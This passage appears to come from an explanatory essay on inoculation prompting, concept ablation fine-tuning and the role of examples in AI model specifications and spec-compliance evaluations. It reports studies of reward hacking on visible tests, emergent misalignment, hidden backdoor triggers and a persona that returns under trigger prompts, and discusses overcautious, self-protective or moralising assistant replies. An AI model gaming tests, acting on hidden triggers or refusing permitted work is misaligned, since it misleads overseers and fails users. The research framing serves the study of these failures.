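According to Tan and colleagues, the method works because the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. Training lowers a loss, which for each reply is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of answering an English question in Spanish, and a 95% chance when the prompt asks for Spanish. The loss from the choice of language is −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9 in the first case and −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 in the second. With the instruction, making the model speak Spanish everywhere could barely lower the loss.

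Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, then tested it on unrelated prompts. When the training prompts included an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model almost always answered the unrelated prompts in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the instruction only to the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

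A further experiment tested this explanation. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals with the instruction "You are Bob". The instruction inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish did. The same method had a weaker effect with Alice, who wrote in capitals. The instruction evidently works through what the model expects, though not equally well for every trait.

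Inoculation with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking, or harmless but odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A placebo instruction that described a coding assistant in similar words without mentioning the flaw did not help.

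Wichers and colleagues tried the method on smaller models and more ordinary faults:

| Training data | Instruction added in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Write code that works only on that test | More correct solutions and fewer hacks |
| Reviews that score high if they mention ambiance | Score reviews with ambiance higher | The best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy |
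| Mathematics help in which the user is always right | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly worse mathematics |
| Persuasive but rude online replies | Write a mean reply | Less rudeness and slightly more persuasion |

In the coding test, two of the four instructions made Qwen-2-7B better than it was before training, even though every training example was a hack. On the reviews, adding a note at the time of use that scores don't depend on the category made only a small difference, so the note was a poor substitute for changing the training.

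### Choosing the wording

Small changes in the instruction can matter a lot. For the mathematics data, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several instructions on the untrained model and choosing the one that brings out the unwanted trait most strongly. In four of the five cases they checked, how strongly an instruction brought out the trait correlated with how much it helped, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90.

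The fifth case fits the explanation poorly, because inoculation worked on Qwen-2-7B even though none of the instructions made the untrained model produce a hack. The instructions may still have made hacks somewhat more likely, though none appeared in the samples. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions asking for harmful advice often failed to produce any, possibly because the models refused. From ten rewordings, the researchers chose one that asked the model to play a villainous adviser.

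### What inoculation can leave behind

An inoculated model can keep the trait and show it when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a set that included ninety answers fitting Hitler's biography, with a formatting instruction that acted as a trigger. Without inoculation, models given the trigger called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Models inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did, but they did so nearly every time when that sentence was in the prompt again. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could also bring the persona back.

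A more specific instruction, which asked for answers a well-known 20th-century person might have given, worked better. The persona returned only with very similar prompts. Training a model on its own replies also helped. GPT-4.1 was trained to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the original instruction, it was misaligned on 12% of general questions when it had written the training replies itself, and on 22% when another model had written them. The version trained on its own replies gave no misaligned answers under two similar but harmless instructions.

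*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* showed that a search for similar wording will miss some of these triggers. Replacing an ordinary instruction with a special token doesn't solve the problem, since even synonyms for the token often triggered misbehaviour in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*.

Inoculation has other side effects. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to show the unwanted trait on request, and early results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation can also suppress the trait a developer wants. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, it used capitals, the wanted trait, less often, and they could not explain why.

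Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduce both the leaks and the lost learning with stratified inoculation. They add the instruction only to the flawed examples. They give the clean 5% a variety of ordinary prompts, including some that forbid the unwanted trait, and repeat them until they make up a quarter of the training. In all six of their tests, the unwanted trait appeared less often than with plain inoculation. A separate comparison in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives figures for one task about sports:

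| Training method | Unwanted trait (0–1): Qwen | Gemma | OLMo | Wanted trait kept: Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 | 0.769 | 0.425 | 89.7% | 94.5% | 49.5% |
| Plain inoculation | 0.285 | 0.194 | 0.424 | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.8% |
| Inoculation adapter | 0.321 | 0.220 | 0.320 | 2.5% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Stratified inoculation | 0.137 | 0.124 | 0.244 | 96.2% | 77.0% | 48.5% |

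Plain inoculation worked poorly here. All three models lost much of the wanted trait, and in OLMo the unwanted one didn't decrease. Stratified inoculation worked far better, but it depends on finding clean examples. Mistaking flawed examples for clean ones made the unwanted trait noticeably more common, while the opposite mistake did little harm. It is therefore safer to leave doubtful examples out of the clean set.

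### Must the developer know the fault in advance?

Wichers and colleagues acknowledge this serious limitation. OpenAI could not have inoculated its first models against goblins, because nobody had noticed the habit yet.

The developer doesn't always need to know the details of the fault. One general instruction about malice worked on three very different datasets. Tan and colleagues also protected a model from a hidden trigger by telling it in training that it behaves unusually when a prompt contains an unusual token, without naming the token. Inoculating against a fault that isn't there seems to do little harm. On clean data, Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the trained tasks, although the model trained on online replies became worse at following instructions. A developer could therefore inoculate against a few likely faults, perhaps ones that another model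 predicts from the data. This would still miss a fault that nobody thought of, and instructions unrelated to the real fault worked poorly.

### Removing a direction inside the network

Like the penalty that protects the default persona, concept ablation fine-tuning changes the training process and leaves the examples as they are. Casademunt and colleagues proposed it in 2025, and Tan and colleagues list it among the alternatives to inoculation. The developer first finds a direction in the network's internal state that corresponds to an unwanted concept, then removes it throughout fine-tuning:

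h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the internal state at one layer, v is a vector of length 1 in the unwanted direction, and h · v measures how much of h lies along v. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the formula gives (0, 4). Training can't reduce the loss by strengthening a signal that the formula deletes, so the model has to fit the examples in some other way.

This method needs no written instruction, but someone still has to recognize the unwanted concept inside the network. Choosing the wrong direction could do harm, as it did when Li, Dai and colleagues removed one model's misalignment direction from another. Because they removed it after training, their result only suggests that the same could happen with this method.

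Other methods also supply the unwanted trait from outside during training, as an inoculation prompt does. Preventative steering adds a direction representing the trait to the model's internal state, so that the weights don't have to produce it. An inoculation adapter is a small extra module, already trained to show the trait, that developers attach during fine-tuning and then remove. In the sports comparison, the adapter prevented almost all of the wanted learning as well, but this result comes from a single task in a paper that proposes a competing method.

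### Three customer-service examples, revised

Suppose a shop wants its assistant to apologize when the shop has made a mistake, and to offer the right remedy. The assistant's prompt has three examples, about a kettle with a cracked lid, a toaster in the wrong colour and a blender that broke after two days. All three replies are the same: "We're so sorry to hear that! A replacement will arrive on Friday."

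A better set gives the model the shop's record along with each message:

| Customer's message | Shop's record | Reply | False lesson removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| My kettle arrived with a cracked lid. | Replacement due {date} | I'm sorry your kettle arrived damaged. A replacement will reach you on {date}. | Everything arrives on Friday |
| Does the blue lamp come with a bulb? | Includes one bulb | Yes, it comes with one bulb. | Every reply needs an apology |
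| You charged me twice for my curtains. | Two payments of {amount}, refund approved | You're right, and I apologize. We're refunding the extra {amount} today. | Every mistake calls for a replacement |
| I ordered a rug in the wrong size. Can I swap it? | Exchanges until {date} | Yes, you can exchange it until {date}. Just choose the new size on your order page. | Any problem calls for an apology |
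| My desk is a week late, and I'm moving on Saturday. What can I do? | In our warehouse, customer can cancel or redirect | The delay is our fault, and I'm sorry. Your desk is still in our warehouse, so you can cancel it for a full refund or have us send it to your new home. For that, just reply with the address and a day that suits you. | Every reply has two short sentences |
| My parcel never came. | Neighbour signed for it on {date} | A neighbour signed for your parcel on {date}. If they don't have it, let us know and we'll trace it. | The customer is always right |

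The products now go beyond kitchen appliances, and no two replies open with the same phrase. Half of the replies apologize, and they alternate with those that don't, so neither the balance nor the last few examples should push the model toward an apology. The rug example is the most useful addition because it distinguishes "apologize when the shop is at fault" from "apologize when something has gone wrong", which the original three examples could not do. The missing-parcel example guards against the problem in the mathematics data, where the user was right in every training example.

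The prompt should also state the rule: apologize once if the record shows that the shop made a mistake, don't apologize otherwise, and take dates and amounts from the record. A strong model might need only that instruction. The shop can find out by testing the prompt with and without the examples on messages unlike those in the examples, such as an angry complaint about a garden chair that the customer broke.

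For fine-tuning, the shop would need many more cases, with real dates and amounts instead of placeholders in braces. It would also need ordinary requests unrelated to orders, and a test of whether the model apologizes when it answers them.

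## What does this mean for examples in a behaviour specification?

An example in a model specification has several kinds of reader, and some see much less of the surrounding text than others. OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the Model Spec, offered guidelines for the researchers and data labellers who create training data. OpenAI was then still working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. Today people, automated graders and models in training all rely on specifications, and an example that works well for one can mislead another.

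### Three readers of the same example

OpenAI still considers people the Spec's primary audience. They read the principle, the example and any caption together, and they know that an example about tobacco isn't meant to be about tobacco in particular. They are likely to generalize too little. Most students who had read the fortress story didn't think of it when they were given the tumour problem, and an employee who knows the tobacco example may not think of it when a user wants a speech in favour of bullfighting. OpenAI sets a useful standard. A reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognizes as clearly inside or outside the rules.

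A model with the specification in its prompt also sees the whole text. If it writes replies, it may copy the wording or layout of the sample replies. If it grades replies, it may instead favour those that sound like the approved samples, or apply a rule too literally. Such biases matter because scores can be used as rewards, which is how an unnoticed bias in a scoring procedure led to ChatGPT's goblins.

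A model trained on material derived from the specification may see less of it than any other reader. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names Claude as its primary audience. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the text to write documents that teach its contents, create conversations in which it might matter, generate responses that fit it, and rank possible responses. A later model can then learn from an answer without seeing the principle behind it. The main danger for that model is over-generalization, which can range from repeating a stock phrase to adopting a different persona. The risk is greater when Claude writes a thousand conversations from one passage, because an accidental feature of that passage may turn up in many of them.

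### A decision and a style in one example

OpenAI keeps the number of examples small. It chooses hard cases near a decision boundary, leaves out extra complexity so that the conflict and its resolution are clear, and relies on larger evaluation suites to cover unusual cases. A secondary aim of the examples is to show the right tone and style, which are difficult to convey in prose.

Most of this is sound, and showing both a compliant and a non-compliant reply keeps the labels balanced. But real requests often arrive with earlier messages, files and a developer's instructions, and a model might not apply a lesson from simplified, one-line prompts to a task with fifty pages of context.

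The secondary aim is harder to reconcile with the first. A writer should vary the style between examples to teach that a decision doesn't depend on it, but should keep the style constant to teach the style itself. The pairs of replies have a similar problem. If the rejected reply makes the wrong decision in the right tone, the pair teaches only the decision. If the reply is also pompous, readers can't tell which fault led to the rejection. It would be clearer to write one pair with the same tone and different decisions, and another with the same decision in different tones.

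A specification can also describe a good response without writing it out, as the constitution's section on helpfulness sometimes does. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, so giving only one may be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so heavy editing would be too liberal. These cases illustrate opposite mistakes and give a model no sample reply to copy. But they can't convey tone, and if Claude later writes full conversations based on them, it will write them with its own verbal habits.

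### What the tobacco example could teach

In OpenAI's example about a business plan for a tobacco company, the two replies are very similar. Both open with "Starting a tobacco company", both go on to mention how difficult this is, and both then introduce a list. The approved list is a structured plan, and the rejected one consists of ethical questions. Several lessons fit this pair:

| Possible lesson | Support in the example | A request that would test it |
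|---|---|---|
| Help with lawful projects without asking for a justification (intended) | Only the rejected reply puts ethics first | A plan for a casino |
| Never discuss ethics | The approved reply doesn't | "What are the moral objections to selling tobacco?" |
| Write any business plan | The approved reply supplies one | A plan for selling cigarettes to schoolchildren |
| Don't ask questions before starting | Only the rejected reply asks any | "Write a plan for my business", with no details |
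| Warn that the task is hard | Both replies do | A plan for a child's lemonade stand |
| Repeat the request in the opening words | Both replies do | "What's the capital of Peru?" |

A person would dismiss most of these at once. OpenAI also explains in a caption that the rejected reply goes wrong by demanding an ethical justification. This rules out the lesson about questions for anyone who reads the caption, including a grader.

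For a model in training, the lesson depends partly on the method. Fine-tuning on the approved reply makes everything in it more probable, including the opening and the warning. Preference training, in its simplest form, increases a difference:

log P(approved reply) − log P(rejected reply)

Both replies begin with the same four words, so those words cancel out in preference training and aren't reinforced. The questions appear only in the rejected reply, so training pushes against them, and without the caption a model could learn to stop asking for details it needs. OpenAI deliberately keeps its training recipes out of the Spec, so outsiders can't tell which of these risks is greater, or whether the company trains on this example.

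### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The February 2025 version described a warm and empathetic default manner and gave guidance on formatting such as bullet points and code snippets, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision removed most of the detailed style guidance, and that style should now adapt to people's preferences. Stronger defaults remain, such as approaching questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

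This eases the conflict between decision and style, because the examples no longer have to teach one house style. It also removes much of the prose that explained which parts of the tone were intentional. Without that prose, the sample replies make up more of the evidence about what OpenAI wants, so if they still share a tone, a model could learn it as a fixed habit.

The revision also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". The name could matter if OpenAI trains models on documents about the Spec, because naming Claude may have helped Anthropic's synthetic documents work.

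Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is much like the old one, which he considered solid. His main new criticism is of the examples whose answers are overdetermined, meaning that several considerations all lead to the same reply.

The revised Spec mentions a situation that could produce either an overdetermined example or a more useful one. A user might later regret sending an angry email, and GPT can raise this, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's regret as the user's decision. An example in which the user asks whether a draft sounds too harsh would teach little, since every reading calls for an honest opinion. An example in which GPT sends the email after the user has heard the warning and says to send it anyway would teach more. A model that respects the user's choice might send it 95% of the time, and one that tries to protect the user from regret might send it 20% of the time,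 so the example favours the first reading by nearly 5 to 1.

Whether an answer is overdetermined also depends on the model reading the example. The tobacco example looks easy to most people but is informative for a model that habitually lectures its users. It can become less useful as models change. OpenAI says that the Spec once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculations, and that newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. A writer can check an example by giving its prompt to a model that hasn't seen the Spec. If the model complies every time, it can learn almost nothing about the decision from the example, although the example's wording can still do harm.

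Mowshowitz also objects to what OpenAI counts as style. The revision downplays "love humanity" and "be curious", which used to have their own sections, and he argues that loving humanity is not a stylistic preference. Style and character are hard to separate in a trained model. For example, the "bad boy" persona that o3-mini mentioned in its reasoning is both a way of speaking and a set of values.

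### One narrow rule and a model's character

In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues warn that training Claude on a narrow rule could affect its behaviour more broadly. Their example is the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". They argue that training Claude to follow it even in unusual cases where it doesn't serve the person could teach Claude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs. That trait might then affect conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

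Bayes' rule suggests that examples of an assistant recommending a professional are most harmful when the user's problem is minor, because a caring assistant would rarely recommend one then. To use invented numbers, suppose that a self-protective assistant recommends a professional in 95% of all emotional conversations. A caring one does so in 90% of serious cases but only 10% of minor ones, such as when someone is sad that a friend has moved away. Three recommendations in serious cases multiply the odds that the assistant is self-protective by about 1.2, while three in minor cases multiply them by about 860. A specification could therefore pair an example that recommends help to someone in danger with one that simply comforts a person who misses a friend.

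The experiments on insecure code and bird names make Anthropic's argument credible. The security-class version of the insecure-code experiment also supports the idea that the motive implied by a reply matters. But no published experiment has trained a model on the rule about professional help. The rule would also be a small part of a company's training data, so its effect could be much weaker than in a model trained on nothing else.

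Askell and colleagues accept that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to identify, and make a model harder to manipulate. They favour a few well-understood rules combined with good judgement, and they try to explain each rule. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* partly support this approach.

### Why keep examples at all?

OpenAI's reasons for writing a detailed specification are also good reasons to keep examples rather than leave only principles, even for a developer worried about all these false lessons. A model rarely has full information about a user's situation, so specific guidance makes its behaviour more consistent across similar requests. Publishing that guidance also lets people tell whether a surprising reply is a mistake or a deliberate choice, and criticize the choice if it was deliberate. OpenAI also found that people inside the company often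 reached agreement once they had described a trade-off precisely enough to disagree about something concrete.

Principles also leave too much open. "Be honest" doesn't settle what to tell someone whose wedding speech isn't funny. The Spec adds that a model should be polite but avoid white lies that amount to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Two careful readers could still disagree about how blunt to be, and a sample reply would narrow that disagreement more than another paragraph of explanation. OpenAI compares this with law, where courts have to interpret a constitution case by case. A more intelligent model would still need examples, because it might predict what most people would accept but can't deduce which of several defensible trade-offs a company has chosen.

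These are stronger reasons for publishing examples than for training on them word for word. A developer could publish one clear example of each hard decision and train the model on many versions of it, with different topics, lengths and tones.

### Do models follow their specifications?

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against guidelines published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It used twenty prompts for each of 118 statements, and language models judged the responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's guidelines 84% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. For GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's Spec, the paper gives both 74% and 79%. All the models are now old, and the figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies because the guidelines differ in difficulty.

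The judges' mistakes are more relevant to examples than the scores are. One statement in OpenAI's Spec, about preventing imminent harm, called for a disclaimer and generic advice. Several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down for it. Ahmed and colleagues blame the judges for following the narrow wording over its spirit, but also call for more precise wording. The wording is probably much of the problem, since it did call for generic advice. The judges made this error even though they had positive and negative examples alongside each statement. Training a model on rewards from such a judge would discourage it from explaining CPR in an emergency.

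A statement about refusals was much easier to judge because its wording was concrete. It called for a brief apology and included sample phrases such as "I can't help with that". GPT models mostly complied, while Claude's longer refusals often did not. The drawback of such concrete wording is that a model could repeat it in every refusal.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which has 596 prompts for 225 clauses of the Spec. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. The compliant answer is one haiku. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response from 1 to 7, with the Spec in its instructions, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

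If the prompts were a random sample, a score of 87% would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. A difference of less than about four points between two models could then easily be due to chance, so the last two scores are effectively tied. The improvement since GPT-4o is far larger. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that part of it may come from testing an older model against newer policies.

The grader also gets a short rubric that explains what compliance means for each prompt. Guo and Wolfe say that the Spec should be enough in theory, but that the rubrics made grading more accurate in practice. So even a strong model with the whole Spec in its prompt, examples included, sometimes needed a rubric to apply it as OpenAI intended.

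### Has anyone varied the examples?

No published study appears to have changed only the examples in a developer's specification and measured the effect on a grader or a trained model, though companies may have run such tests privately. SpecEval and the Model Spec Evals keep the text fixed and compare models. Independent advice on specifications is also scarce, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, a Safe AI Forum paper that proposes guidance and lists eight open problems.

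*Beyond Recall* (2026) comes closest. The researchers took a specification used to personalize a model's answers and removed single sentences from it in 16 cases where scores had previously jumped. Removal lowered the score by 0.05 points on average (95% confidence interval −0.35 to +0.45). Replacing the specification with a wrong one did make a difference, so the text as a whole mattered. The paper suggests that several sentences taught the same behaviour, so each added little on its own. The test was small and didn't involve examples or a developer's rules. Still, it suggests that deleting one example from a long, repetitive document may show no effect even if the examples matter together.

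Evidence from prompting experiments applies most directly to a grader, or to a model that has the specification in its prompt. But most of those experiments used small models, examples without explanations, and a fixed list of labels. A leading model that reads examples with their explanations is probably much less affected by the order and balance of the examples. A preference for replies that resemble the examples is a more plausible risk, but this is inferred from other settings.

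Fine-tuning experiments show what can happen to a model trained on material derived from a specification, but they don't measure how often it will happen. The most dramatic changes followed training on a single theme, whereas a specification covers hundreds of subjects. Findings about verbal habits apply more directly, since ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins appeared in ordinary commercial training.

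The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on a grader. Researchers could prepare one version of a specification without examples, one with overdetermined examples, one with boundary cases, and one with the same boundary cases in a different tone. People would label a set of replies as compliant or not, and the grader would then score them under each version. If changing only the tone of the examples altered the scores, the grader would be rewarding style.

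Testing a trained model would take much more work and compute, because each version would need its own training data and several training runs. An overall compliance rate from a few hundred prompts could easily miss a difference of two or three points. The test should therefore concentrate on requests where the possible lessons lead to different answers, such as the vague business plan or the lemonade stand.
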